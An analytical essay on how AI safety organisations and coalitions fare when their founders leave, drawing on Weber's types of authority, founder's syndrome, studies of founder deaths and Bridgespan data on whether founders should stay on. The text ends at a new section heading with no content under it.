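# How AI safety organisations and coalitions fare when their founding leaders leave

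## What does an organisation lose when its founder leaves?

AI safety organisations try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. They include research institutes, campaign groups, and teams inside AI companies or governments. Many are young, and in many of them the founder still raises the money, chooses the direction and speaks in public. Succession is the process of replacing one leader with another, including the preparation beforehand and the adjustment afterwards. It is routine in a university or a ministry, but riskier where money, decisions, relationships and standing depend on the founder personally. Founder dependence is the extent to which an organisation relies on its founder for these things. A founder's departure can damage cohesion (whether staff and members stay and work together), strategy, and legitimacy (whether members, funders, allies and the public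 accept that a leader or organisation is entitled to act and speak as it does).

### Four things a founder may hold

Suppose the founder and director of a twelve-person institute that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour resigns. The next day, the institute still has its bank account, lease, employment contracts and a board with the legal power to appoint a new director.

Two-thirds of the budget comes from one foundation. Its programme officer read the founder's early papers, talks to her every few weeks and has renewed the grant twice because of those talks. The present grant runs for eight more months, so salaries are safe for now. But researchers with other offers may not wait that long to learn whether it will be renewed, and once two of them have left, a renewal is harder to justify. Losing funders' trust can therefore hurt cohesion well before the money runs out.

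The founder also had the authority to settle strategy. Half the staff want to sell tests to AI companies, and the other half think the fees would compromise the results. She decided against selling, and those who disagreed went along because she had hired them and had been right before. An acting director can repeat her decision and find staff arguing about it again a week later. The institute may then drift, split, or stick to her last decision after the reasons for it no longer apply.

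The institute also loses some of the founder's ties with allies and hosts. A university lends it rooms because the dean is a former colleague of hers, and a friend at an AI company arranges early access to new models. Nobody wrote these arrangements down, and some will lapse because no one else knows whom to contact. Without early access, the research plan has to change, even if the staff would prefer to keep it.

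An organisation also loses its founder's public standing. Legislators invite her to hearings, journalists quote her, and the organisation became known through her. Even a successor who is a better scientist may not be invited. If the founder keeps speaking publicly as a private person, outsiders may take her opinions for the organisation's, and the successor then has to spend time correcting the mistake.

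A founder may not have all four. A reserved researcher may have funders' complete trust but no public name, and a well-known campaigner may have a deputy who handles every grant. But losing one can lead to losing another. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) records that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, one of the larger AI safety funders, withdrew a grant recommendation to an individual researcher in October 2026, three days after publishing it, because of public statements he had made. Although the case did not involve an institute, it shows how quickly a funder can withdraw support when a person's standing changes.

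### Weber on authority that belongs to a person

Max Weber's three types of authority suggest possible reasons why the staff accepted a decision that half of them thought wrong. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the German sociologist classified authority by why people accept it. Under legal authority, they obey rules, and they obey a person only as the holder of an office and within the limits of that office. Under traditional authority, they are loyal to whoever occupies a position that custom has made sacred. Under charismatic authority, they are devoted to one individual whom they believe to have exceptional qualities. Weber put a possible swindler in the same class as a prophet because the definition depends on what followers believe about the leader, whether or not they are right.

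In Weber's pure type of charismatic authority, the leader has disciples and no officials. The disciples have no fixed duties, careers or body of rules, and the leader steps in whenever one of them seems unequal to a task. The group lives on gifts and looks down on regular income. A small institute with vague job descriptions and a budget made of grants partly resembles this. But twelve salaried people with contracts and a board are already under legal authority, and Weber held that his types seldom occur in pure form. The institute does not know how much of the staff's obedience went to the director's post and how much to the woman who held it, and her resignation is the first real test.

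Even while a charismatic leader is present, her authority is likely to disappear if her leadership fails for long to benefit her followers. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Routinization* entry, charismatic authority "cannot directly survive the loss of the leader". It has to turn into authority held by offices, rules or tradition, a change Weber called routinisation.

He explained the change by people's interests. Followers want the community to continue, and the leader's staff want this even more because their income, their position and their chance of an ordinary family life depend on it. A few enthusiasts will live for the cause on sporadic gifts, but most people need to earn a living from it in the long run, and a movement that cannot offer them one falls apart. The employees of the invented institute therefore have good personal reasons to want a successor quickly,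 so their wish for one is weak evidence that the institute ought to continue.

Weber listed six ways of finding the next leader, and they differ in what makes followers accept the newcomer.

- **Designation by the leader.** Weber thought this very common. In a nonprofit the founder names her deputy and the board confirms the choice. The deputy's legitimacy comes from the act of naming, so it is worth as much as the founder's own reputation on the day she leaves. If she dies without naming anyone, or leaves in disgrace, this route is closed.

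- **Choice by the staff.** The nearest modern form is a group of senior researchers who agree on one of themselves and take the name to the board. Weber insisted that the original form was no election. The disciples had a duty to find the right person, a minority might be right against the majority, and groups often required unanimity. The new director starts with the consent of close colleagues but has less freedom than the founder had. A charismatic leader can refuse to have entry tests for the inner circle, Weber observed, while a successor whom the staff have chosen cannot. By the same logic a director who owes the post to five colleagues will find it hard to close a project that one of them runs.

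- **Heredity.** Here followers believe that the special quality runs in the family, and they come to respect the heir's position even when the heir has no charisma at all. Family foundations in which a son or daughter takes the chair are the literal case. Research institutes rarely have heirs. A co-founder is a loose equivalent, since people may accept her because she was there at the start, whatever they think of her as a manager.

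- **Transfer to an office.** The early examples are rituals such as the anointing of priests and the crowning of kings, through which the special quality passes to the post and stays there whoever holds it. A nonprofit does something similar with a board vote, a written job description, a public announcement and a new signature at the bank. This makes later successions easier too, because acceptance no longer depends on the person. It also provokes a particular complaint. From the Donatists of late antiquity to the Puritan revolution, Weber wrote, Christians fought over whether an office could carry authority apart from the merits of its holder. Staff who grumble that the new director has not earned the job are making a milder version of the same point.

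The remaining two routes are a search for someone who meets set criteria, as in the choice of a Dalai Lama, and selection by a technique such as an oracle or drawing lots. Recruitment against a written profile is a secular counterpart of the first, and an open competition with published scoring is a counterpart of the second. In both, people accept the new leader because they accept how that person was chosen.

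Weber supported his scheme with historical examples and did not count successes and failures. A board can therefore use it to understand what a successor's authority will rest on, but not to decide which route to succession works best. Later researchers have tried to measure how organisations perform after a founder leaves.

### Founder's syndrome

People who advise charities worry at least as much about the years before the founder leaves. They use the term "founder's syndrome" for the trouble caused when a founder keeps disproportionate power as the organisation grows. The Texas Commission on the Arts' *Challenge of Founder's Syndrome* lists the usual signs. The founder finds it hard to delegate or to train a possible successor, and only she knows exactly how each grant was spent. The mission, fundraising and programmes are all identified with her, and eventually the quality of the work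 begins to decline. A complacent or over-loyal board makes these problems worse.

Most of that list describes high founder dependence with a judgement on the founder's conduct added. But a founder who delegates gladly may still be the only person the main funder trusts, and she will leave as large a gap as a domineering founder would. A domineering chief also doesn't have to be a founder. *When Founder's Syndrome Is Used for Personal Gain* (2021) applies the term "founder's syndrome" to a charismatic executive who had not started the nonprofit he ran, and whose board left him unchecked because he had made the nonprofit grow.

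An article critical of the idea of founder's syndrome (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2013) reported finding only one study that had looked for evidence of it in the nonprofit sector. In *Toward an Understanding of Founder's Syndrome*, Block and Rosenberg (2002) asked nonprofits in Colorado about their governance and compared those led by a founder with the rest. They focused on privilege, meaning the use of a favoured position in an organisation to achieve ends that others there may not share.

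Some of the answers fit the stereotype. Board members had term limits in 31 per cent of founder-led organisations and 49 per cent of the others. Boards met at least quarterly in 80 per cent of founder-led organisations and 87 per cent of the others. In both groups, three-quarters of respondents thought either the executive director or the board chair had the most influence in board meetings, but respondents in founder-led organisations were more likely to name the director. Contrary to the stereotype, founder-led organisations were more likely to have reviewed their mission in the past year, get full participation at board meetings and send out the agenda in advance. Block and Rosenberg concluded that there was "considerable truth to some of the rumors and stories about founder's syndrome". Nonprofit Quarterly's critic called the results inconclusive.

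The critic's argument is stronger. Nonprofit Quarterly gives the percentages without the number of organisations behind them. If each group had thirty organisations, chance could easily produce the eighteen-point gap. With 150 in each, chance would be an unlikely explanation for that gap, but could still explain the seven-point one. The founder-led organisations also had smaller budgets, and small charities may have fewer formal rules whoever runs them. Finally, term limits and meeting schedules do not show whether an organisation did its work well or how it fared after its founder left.

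The article's larger objection is that the label blames a founder's personality for the board's faults. The Smithsonian Institution's chief in the mid-2000s had grand manners and refused to delegate, but was not a founder. Businesses often prepare poorly for a handover too. A 2010 Stanford survey found that slightly more than half of companies could not name a successor if they needed one immediately. Founders also struggle to shake off the label, because people who use it tend to count denial as a symptom. It does the most harm in a dispute about the mission, where a founder who defends the original purpose may be right but ignored. The article recommends that boards hire managers with the skills the founder lacks, put financial controls in place, and keep her until others have learned to think as she does, out of concern that founders leave too early.

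The weak point in this defence is that founders usually pick the first board. The article concedes that such boards may defer too much. In an interview published by Carleton University, Cathy Barr, discussing a guide to founder's syndrome, says that some founders deliberately try to keep board members from learning what a board should do, and that some board chairs are afraid to raise succession with founders who are eighty years old. In such cases the founder is partly responsible for the board's failure, so it makes little sense to blame only one of them. On this evidence, founder's syndrome is a fair list of warning signs but does little to explain an organisation's problems.

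### How the founder goes, and from what

How a founder leaves affects how much her successor can inherit. If she plans her departure months ahead, she can take her deputy to meetings with the foundation, write down who arranges model access, and let the deputy decide a dispute or two while the founder is still there to back the decision. A sudden departure through death, illness or immediate resignation leaves no time for this. If a board, funder or parent body forces her out, some staff may stay loyal to her, and the successor owes the post to the people who removed her.

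A departure can also be partial. The founder gives up the top job but keeps a role such as a board seat, an advisory post or a research position, or simply keeps turning up. The Texas Commission on the Arts describes an opera company whose founder promised to stay for two weeks after her replacement arrived. Four months later she was still coming in every day, and the company's lawyer eventually ordered her off the premises. Titles are a poor guide to a founder's remaining influence. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on AI safety and other causes, now has someone else as chief executive and lists the barrister who started it simply as "Founder", so an outsider can't tell how much she still decides. Research is divided on whether a founder does better to stay in some role or make a clean break. In practice, these kinds of departure overlap. A board may force a founder out and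 still give her a year to hand over, and a carefully planned exit may turn out to be partial.

The loss also depends on whether the founder led an independent organisation or a coalition. An independent organisation has its own bank account and a board that can appoint the next director. A coalition, in which separate groups act together while each keeps its own leadership, may have neither. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget. The convener of such a body has little except relationships and standing, so a departure puts those at risk. Members can stop taking part without having to resign, but their own institutions carry on as before and nobody loses a salary.

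By contrast, a unit inside a larger body, such as a safety team in an AI company, gets its money and legal status from its parent. The parent can appoint a new head immediately, merge the team with another, or leave the post empty. Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, lost the head of its AI safety programme in July 2026. Manifund reports that by 1 November the foundation had listed no successor on its website and had announced no awards from two calls for proposals whose decisions were due that summer. The delay may have other causes. The foundation was never in danger, but applicants who had dealt with the former head had to wait.

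### Why AI safety groups lean on their founders

Many AI safety organisations are young. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 69 technical research groups, 53 of which were founded in 2021 or later, and 45 governance and advocacy groups, 26 of which were founded in the same period. Organisations this young have had little time to go through even one change of leader, or to develop customs that a successor could rely on.

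They are also small. The median technical group on the list has five staff and the median governance or advocacy group has eight, so the invented institute of twelve would be larger than 54 of the 69 technical groups. Thirteen of the technical entries are the names of individual researchers, mostly professors with a university group. The staff numbers are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* bases them on team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, plus what its author calls an intuitive guess. The list gives ten technical staff for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a member of the group put the number at about eighteen. It also gives ten staff for the Chinese association that reportedly has none. Even if every true figure were double the estimate, the typical technical group would have only about ten people.

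A small organisation has few possible successors on its staff. MATS Research, part of a programme that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that a shortage of senior researchers who can supervise others was holding organisations back. The interviews were about hiring, not succession, but people who can supervise are the natural candidates to take over. Some of those available already have commitments to several organisations. The 2026 mapping exercise repeatedly found the same people in leading or advisory posts, often because they had funded the organisations, so one person's withdrawal can affect several groups at once.

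Funding is also concentrated. In Manifund's table, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million in 2025, and the next largest funder, Longview, gave $60 million. Coefficient's share of the table's total is roughly 70%, though some grants are counted twice because they pass from one funder to another. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* compares the situation to monopsony, a market with a single buyer, but acknowledges that AI safety has several other funders. When a founder leaves, a handful of grant officers may therefore decide whether the successor has a budget. This concentration could also help the successor, who can win over one funder who already knows the whole staff in a single conversation, but not thirty small donors.

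Funding seems to be becoming less concentrated. For 2026, Manifund expects $1 billion from Coefficient and about $850 million from everyone else, including $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing in 2025. These are plans, and Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) notes that the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation have been in the field for a long time. The founder of an older group may therefore have known them for years before any successor meets them. Some newer funding goes to chosen people rather than set projects. One example is the GTR AI Safety Fund, which a German investor launched in September 2026 with €50 million to spend over three to seven years. The fund also pays for building organisations, but a grant based on confidence in one person comes into question when that person resigns.

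## Do organisations fare worse after a founder goes?

Comparing organisations before and after a founder leaves can mislead us about whether the departure did harm. Some founders leave because the organisation is failing, and it would have kept failing if they had stayed. Others leave because it has grown beyond what they can manage, and it would probably have kept growing.

### Failure and success both push founders out

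Gutiérrez, Nunez Nickel and Gomez-Mejia followed every Spanish newspaper from 1966 to 1993 and found that performance tended to fall before a change of executive. A researcher who saw only that newspapers with new executives were struggling could easily blame the change. Haveman and Khaire (2004), in *Survival beyond succession?*, recount a similar argument among sociologists about baseball. Grusky thought poor performance led to a change of manager, which then disrupted the team and made it play worse. Gamson and Scotch reanalysed his data and saw no visible change in performance in either direction.

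Founders can also lose the job because their company is succeeding. In *Founder-CEO Succession and the Paradox of Entrepreneurial Success* (2003), Noam Wasserman studied 202 Internet firms and found that founders were much more likely to be replaced as chief executive after the firm finished its product or raised a round of money from outside investors. In *When Founders are Replaced* (2012), a talk about his data on start-ups, he reported that half the founders were no longer chief executive a little over four years after founding, and that the board had started 73 per cent of these changes. By the third round of financing, 52 per cent of founders no longer held the post.

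Wasserman's explanation is that new funding and a finished product make a firm grow fast, often beyond the founder's skills, while the new investors join the board that judges the founder. Founders who have just succeeded are also the least willing to hear that they should step aside. He called this the paradox of entrepreneurial success.

Departures from failing and growing organisations bias a before-and-after comparison in opposite directions. One charity's income might be falling by a tenth each year while another's is rising by a fifth. If both replace their founders and these trends continue unchanged, the first departure will look harmful and the second helpful, although neither made any difference. Averaging them doesn't solve the problem, because the result then depends on the mix of failing and growing charities in the sample.

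### Deaths as natural experiments

Economists therefore look for departures that have little to do with how the organisation was doing. Sudden deaths are the clearest example. They serve as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that divides similar organisations roughly as a lottery would. Researchers still need a comparison group, because organisations' fortunes change over time anyway.

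Suppose that twenty research groups lose their founders to sudden deaths. Their average output, on some index, falls from 100 before the deaths to 70 three years later. Over the same period money becomes scarcer, and twenty similar groups that kept their founders fall from 100 to 95. The usual calculation, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the second change from the first:

(70 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −30 − (−5) = −25

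So the estimated effect of losing a founder is a fall of 25 points, and the other 5 points reflect the bad times everyone went through.

The subtraction is right only if the groups whose founders died would also have lost 5 points had the founders lived. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two sets of groups followed similar trends before the deaths. If the founders had been ill for a year and had stopped applying for grants, their groups might have fallen to 85 even if the founders had lived. The deaths would then account for only 15 points.

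An average of 70 also doesn't show what happened to any one group. All twenty may have shrunk by 30 per cent, or six may have closed while fourteen stayed the same size. A successor would want to know which, because they would need to plan for a smaller organisation in the first case and hold enough cash to survive a crisis in the second.

### Start-ups whose founder died

In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, Becker and Hvide (2015) applied this method to companies started in Norway between 1999 and 2007. They took the 16,127 firms that had at least one employee at the end of the first year and were initially majority-owned by one person. Of these owners, 205 died before the end of 2010. Becker and Hvide matched each of their firms with a similar one started in the same year whose founder lived, and compared the yearly accounts of both up to 2012.

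A founder's death reduced a firm's survival by about 25 per cent and doubled its probability of bankruptcy. Sales fell steeply, and staff numbers fell less. After four or five years, the firms that had lost their founders showed no sign of catching up, although Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery. These firms had not differed from the others in starting capital or staff, and they had not been doing worse before the death, so it is unlikely that business troubles caused the deaths.

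The effect was strong in all but the largest fifth of firms, including those with five to eight employees, so it wasn't limited to one-person firms that closed when their founder died. It was also strong when the founder died within the firm's first seven years, and weaker after that. The effect was larger in sectors with highly educated founders and heavy spending on research.

Becker and Hvide tested whether any sudden change of leader does this much damage by comparing firms whose founding chief executive had died with firms that had lost a chief executive who was not a founder. Both kinds of firm had to find a new leader without warning, but those that lost a founder did much worse. Becker and Hvide concluded that founders contribute something that hired managers do not.

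That conclusion needs qualifying for nonprofits. When a majority owner dies, control of the company passes to the heirs, which does not happen when a hired manager dies, so part of the extra damage may come from the change of owner. Becker and Hvide considered two versions of this worry. Bankruptcies doubled, which would not have happened if heirs were simply choosing to close healthy firms. Family firms seemed more resilient, whereas they should have suffered most if incompetent relatives were to blame. Neither test rules out harm from months of uncertainty over who controls the shares, which a charity would avoid because it has no shares to inherit.

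The published version of the study, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths. According to Monash University's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, it includes 73,000 firms and defines a founder as anyone who began with at least a tenth of the shares. In small start-ups the main harm was again closure. Larger ones tended to grow less, and their sales were about 60 per cent lower on average. The earlier version had found no effect among its largest firms, possibly because they varied so much. The published version, with seven times as many deaths, suggests that larger firms are harmed too, though the two versions may define small and large differently.

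American data cast doubt on how special founders are. NBER's *Assessing the Importance of Key Personnel at Startup Firms* compared 25,000 start-ups that lost a founder or early employee to a premature death with similar firms that did not. The losses in survival, growth and productivity were large and lasting. An earlier version, *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* (Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2023), looked only at non-founders who joined in the first year, and found that losing one of them also did serious harm. The Norwegian comparison was with hired chief executives, many of whom must have arrived later. The two findings could both be true if the people who are hardest to replace are those who were there when the organisation took shape. In an AI safety institute of eight people, the second researcher to join may then be nearly as hard to replace as the founder, and a succession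 plan that covers only the founder would leave out such early staff.

In an unpublished paper, Medeiros (2021) combined Brazilian central bank records with records of founders' deaths. Firms that lost a founder became 7 percentage points more likely to default on their debts. In an earlier draft, Medeiros estimated that their credit fell by 63 per cent. Most of the effect came from founders who had also been managers. Foundations don't expect repayment, but like banks they have to judge whether the people left behind can do what the founder promised.

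Rice Business' *Founder turnover can leave startups stranded* reports on strategy changes at 33,000 start-ups. Minjae Kim and Danny Kim took a move to another place or industry as a sign that a firm had changed its focus or its customers. After losing a founder, firms often became less likely to make such a move, especially when they were in trouble. This runs against the common hope that a new leader brings fresh ideas, but it would fit with staff sticking to the founder's last decision.

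### When a star scientist dies

A start-up's founder usually owns and runs it, but a leading scientist may affect her collaborators' work without either kind of power over them. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) measured this effect in *Superstar Extinction*. They began with 10,349 eminent American life scientists and found 248 who had died between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They then used obituaries to exclude the 136 whose deaths colleagues could have expected, which left 112.

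These 112 scientists had written papers with 5,267 faculty members at American medical schools. Azoulay and colleagues paired nearly all the coauthors with similar researchers whose eminent collaborator had not died. They counted each person's papers every year, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. After the star's death, the coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent. Some of that loss was papers they would have written with the star, but their output with other people also fell by about 5 per cent.

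The decline became statistically clear only three or four years after the death, and it did not reverse. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors first used up the star's last ideas, and that the loss became noticeable when their grants, which typically ran for three to five years, came up for renewal. Grief would probably have caused a sharp fall followed by a recovery. As a check, they gave invented dates of death to the stars whose coauthors formed the comparison group, and the estimated effect was zero.

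They then asked what the coauthors had lost. Losses were no greater where the star had sat on the committees that review applications to the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which suggests that she had not mattered mainly as a route to money. Her former trainees and colleagues at the same institution lost no more than other coauthors. The clearest difference was among the quarter of coauthors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, who had an extra loss of about 11 per cent on top of the roughly 6 per cent that the others lost. Azoulay and colleagues therefore think the star had probably been a source of ideas, though they allow that she might have helped in ways they could not measure, such as influence with journal editors.

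A loss of 8 per cent is reassuringly small beside the Norwegian figures, probably because most coauthors had their own laboratories and had last published with the star nine years earlier. Staff at an AI safety institute are more exposed if their salaries depend on the founder's grants. Introducing a successor to the funders is the easiest way to prepare, but it would do little about a shortage of ideas. The study also covers only the star's collaborators, and Azoulay and Graff Zivin later found that newcomers moved into the field after a star's death.

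### Does a founder's zeal raise the risk?

Few of the Norwegian founders were probably trying to change the world, and the scientists' careers did not depend on a cause. The closest evidence for organisations that exist to promote a belief is about editors and publishers in the press. That evidence is older, and it is weaker because they left for many different reasons.

Sociologists' succession-crisis hypothesis holds that a change of leader interrupts command, disrupts routines and makes employees feel insecure. Haveman and Khaire list Carroll's study of newspapers (1984) among those that support it. They also cite Carroll for the point that a young organisation has to redefine the founder's job when she leaves, because the job developed around her. In *Ghosts of Managers Past* (1993), a study of small organisations, Haveman found that succession raised the risk of closure, more so in young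 organisations, and that the risk faded with time. Gutiérrez and colleagues, however, found that changing executives improved Spanish newspapers' chances of survival, even though the change usually followed a decline. They studied executives in general, not founders specifically, and a top executive who had been secure in the job for too long may have been holding the paper back.

Haveman and Khaire thought results conflicted because the effect depends on the kind of founder. They assembled records of 2,593 American magazines that began between 1741 and 1860, of which 2,040 permanently stopped publishing within that period. Many depended heavily on one person. Charles Brockden Brown, for example, wrote almost all the original material in his *Literary Magazine and American Register*. Editors chose the content while publishers handled money and printing, so Haveman and Khaire could test whether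 losing the editor did more harm than losing the publisher.

In the year-by-year analysis, 256 founding editors and 241 founding publishers left. After adjusting for the magazine's age, location and several other factors, a founding editor's exit raised the rate of closure by about 74 per cent, with a margin of error from roughly 12 to 170 per cent. A founding publisher's exit raised it by about 42 per cent, but that figure could be due to chance. Haveman and Khaire concluded that the editor's departure mattered more. However, the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the uncertainty around it, so the two departures could have been equally harmful.

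The study measured zeal by counting words that expressed strong commitment to a cause in the opening manifestos of 120 magazines. Religious and social-reform magazines scored highest, political ones in the middle, and medical and scientific ones near the bottom. Zealous magazines generally lived longer, but they were harmed more by losing a founding editor. Each step up this three-step scale increased the harm of the editor's exit by about half. The suggested reason is that a competent editor is easier to hire than one who also believes in the magazine's cause.

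A label in the results table gives the scale in the opposite direction from the text, with 1 for high zeal and 3 for low, which would reverse this finding. The label is probably a mistake, since the average score in the data fits the text's version better, but the study's central result depends on which direction is correct.

Haveman and Khaire also expected more trouble when a single founder had been both editor and publisher, because such a person would have had less need to recruit like-minded colleagues and so would leave fewer behind. They concluded that losing such a founder was especially harmful only in zealous magazines, where each step up the scale roughly doubled the damage. In their table, however, these exits have a significant effect across all magazines, so the harm may be more general than they say.

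Magazines backed by a church, college or learned society had a rate of closure about 37 per cent lower than those without such backing. It is less clear whether backing also reduced the harm of losing a founder. It may have done so for zealous magazines, perhaps because a church could supply another believer, but that result is borderline.

The larger difficulty is that an editor may leave because subscribers have stopped paying and the magazine is about to fold. Studying deaths was meant to avoid this problem. Haveman and Khaire had no reliable circulation figures for many titles and used age as a stand-in for size, so they could not fully separate the effects of a departure from the trouble that prompted it. Their sources also cover only about 40 per cent of the magazines that existed, and short-lived ones are the most likely to be missing. They assigned zeal by type of magazine, so a mild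 religious monthly scored the same as a fierce one. The result on zeal is best treated as a plausible guess with some support, whereas the harm from a founder's sudden death in a young firm is well established.

### What carries over to research and campaign groups

The findings on size and age apply best to AI safety groups, most of which are small and young enough to resemble the firms where the Norwegian founders' deaths did the most damage. Many of their founders also do several jobs, much like the magazine founders who were both editor and publisher. If the finding on zeal is right, a campaign group built on its founder's convictions is more at risk from its founder's departure than an institute that sells technical tests, though people also join AI safety research for the cause.

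The size of these effects is a poor guide to other kinds of departure. A planned departure should usually do less harm than a sudden death, which allows no handover. A founder who leaves after a quarrel can do more harm than a death would, by starting a rival group and taking half the staff and the main donor along. None of the figures above measures the effect of such a split or shows whether a founder who leaves on good terms should keep a role, a question the Bridgespan Group has studied among nonprofits.

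A more useful lesson is that the effects can take time to appear. The scientists' coauthors looked almost normal for three years. A research institute that publishes as much as ever in the year after its founder leaves may be using grants she won to finish projects she designed. A board can better judge the succession by looking at what staff have started since, and at whether a funder has renewed a grant based on the new director's plans.

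Sales and survival are poor measures of whether an organisation achieves its mission. An abolitionist magazine could close because slavery had ended, and an AI safety group could sensibly close because a government body had taken over its work. A group can also survive for years after it has stopped being useful, particularly if its funders are loyal. Counting papers works a little better for a research institute but doesn't measure whether anyone acts on them. The test for a campaign group is whether it changed laws or company policies, and informed people could easily disagree about that.

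Even with a good measure, researchers would have too few cases. The list of AI safety groups in the previous section has 114 entries. Suppose twenty of them lost a founder and twelve of those were still working five years later, compared with sixteen of twenty similar groups that kept their founders. Survival would then be a quarter lower among the groups that lost a founder, about what Becker and Hvide found in Norway, but with so few groups the difference could easily be due to chance.

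## Should a departing founder stay on or make a clean break?

A founder who leaves on good terms can make a clean break or keep a role in the organisation. Some founders of AI safety groups have kept a role.

The main argument for a clean break is that it strengthens the successor's authority. Suppose the founder of the twelve-person institute described earlier joins its board, and her successor decides to sell safety tests to AI companies. Half the staff oppose the fees and know that the founder always did too. Even if she says nothing, they may treat the decision as provisional because she could still get it reversed. If she has left the institute entirely, they have to take their objections to the successor. A clean break also lets the board consider candidates who would refuse to work beside a founder.

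By staying, the founder can pass on relationships and knowledge that she would otherwise take with her. If she spends the eight months left on the institute's main grant introducing her successor, the programme officer who trusts her can get to know the new director before deciding whether to renew it. She can also explain why earlier projects failed, and staff who joined because of her may be slower to leave. But her visible involvement can undermine the successor even as it reassures the funder.

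### The Bridgespan study

In *Making Founder Successions Work*, Tuomala, Yeh and Milway (2018) of the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, concluded that the usual advice to make a clean break is often wrong. They started with 20,563 American nonprofits founded after 1975 with revenue above $3 million, leaving out hospitals, universities and some other kinds. In a random sample of 2,000, they found 106 whose founder had handed over between 2009 and 2015. They also surveyed board members and nonprofit leaders, whose 538 responses covered 202 founder transitions, and interviewed 49 people at 31 organisations.

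In the survey, founders kept a role in 45 per cent of transitions. The role was a large one on the staff or the board in 23 per cent, and a light one, usually as an adviser or consultant, in 22 per cent. Another 31 per cent of transitions were amicable clean breaks, and in the remaining 24 per cent the founder was pushed out or dismissed. Of the organisations whose founder stayed in some role, 75 per cent thought the benefits justified the complications. Nearly half of the others thought the transition would have gone better if the founder had kept a role.

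Tuomala and colleagues compared founder transitions on three measures and found the best results at organisations where the founder stayed on and the successor already worked there. They also compared chief executives who were not founders but had served for more than ten years, setting those who stayed in some role against those who did not.

| Measure | Founder stayed, inside successor | All other founder transitions | Long-serving chief stayed | Long-serving chief left |
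|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew faster than in a control group | 47% | 39% | 39% | 24% |
| Successor lasted more than three years | 73% | 65% | 80% | 64% |
| Organisation called the transition a success | 88% | 69% | 87% | 67% |

Of the things continuing founders did, respondents rated fundraising highest, with 87 per cent reporting a positive effect. When founders helped to set strategy, 74 per cent of respondents thought the effect was good if the founder was on the board, compared with 36 per cent if the founder was on the staff. For mentoring the successor, the figures were 58 per cent for board members and 80 per cent for staff. The staff figures are uncertain because only about one founder in ten stayed on as an employee, or roughly twenty people in the whole survey.

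### Problems with the comparison

The comparison's biggest weakness is that "all other founder transitions" includes involuntary ones, which Tuomala and colleagues describe as the least likely to succeed. Suppose these made up 30 per cent of the comparison group and only 40 per cent of them were called a success. About 81 per cent of the amicable transitions must then have succeeded for the whole group to average 69 per cent, and the advantage of keeping the founder with an inside successor would be 7 percentage points instead of 19. A board choosing between two amicable arrangements needs a comparison that excludes involuntary transitions, which the published figures don't provide.

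Even among amicable transitions, founders are more likely to stay where things have gone well. Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays On as Board Chair*, found this pattern at technology companies. At the companies with the worst shareholder returns before the change, 15 former chief executives were still chairing the board a year later and 37 had left immediately. At those with the best returns, 28 stayed and 26 left. If nonprofits behave similarly, some of the success Bridgespan found may predate the founder's new role.

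The revenue result could also be due to chance. It comes from the 106 transitions in the random sample, and even if these had split evenly between the two groups, which would make the comparison as reliable as possible, chance alone would often produce an eight-point gap. The same applies to the gap in how long successors lasted. The 19-point gap in self-reported success is too large to dismiss as chance, but it depends on the opinions of people who may have arranged the transition themselves, and organisations that had closed were unlikely to answer the survey.

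Revenue is also a doubtful measure when the founder has stayed on to raise money. Donors may still be giving because of her, in which case the successor's ability to raise money is untested until she stops. A successor who lasts more than three years may be doing well, or may have avoided conflict by changing little.

Bridgespan also has a commercial interest, because it advises nonprofits on developing future leaders and a continuing role takes more planning than a clean break. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of the figures, though it doesn't show that they are biased. The sample also leaves out nonprofits with revenue below $3 million, so it probably excludes organisations the size of most AI safety groups.

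### Inside and outside successors

Because Bridgespan's main result combines an inside successor with a continuing founder, it can't show which of the two helped. Researchers would need to compare inside and outside successors, each with and without the founder staying on. Tuomala and colleagues write that inside successors are far less likely to fail in their first three years, but they don't give separate figures for insiders and outsiders. The results for long-serving chief executives suggest that staying may help whoever takes over, though the same selection problem applies.

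Boards have good reason to expect insiders to do well. Insiders know the staff and the work, and the board has already seen them make decisions. An insider has often worked with the founder for years, so both can judge whether the new arrangement is likely to succeed. At Family Promise, an American charity for homeless families, the founder and successor had worked together for twelve years before the handover. Citizen Schools, an education nonprofit, first hired an outsider, who resigned after 19 months. It then promoted its president, who had worked there for ten years and had earlier doubted that she was ready.

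But an insider may also be easier for the founder to control. Jason Schloetzer and two colleagues studied 358 changes of chief executive at large American companies between 1998 and 2001. Companies that kept the former chief on the board were more likely to appoint a younger insider who had never run a company, he reports in *When Is it Wise to Retain Former CEOs on the Board?* (Chief Executive). In a nonprofit, a founder who chooses her deputy as successor and then joins the board could in effect remain in charge, and the transition might look smooth for years because little had changed.

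A founder who stays on could help a successor from outside more than one from inside, because an outsider has more to learn. In *Ownership matters*, Scheef (2025) found some support for this in data on large American companies from 2003 to 2022. Having the former chief executive as board chair was associated with better results as family control increased, and within family-controlled firms this association was stronger when the successor came from outside. Nonprofits have no family shareholders, but some resemble family firms in their loyalty to one person. For those nonprofits, Scheef's result is a reason to doubt that only successors from inside benefit when the founder stays.

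Many boards will have little choice. A separate Bridgespan survey found that nonprofits filled only 30 per cent of key leadership posts by promoting their own staff, about half the rate in companies.

### Evidence that founders do harm by staying

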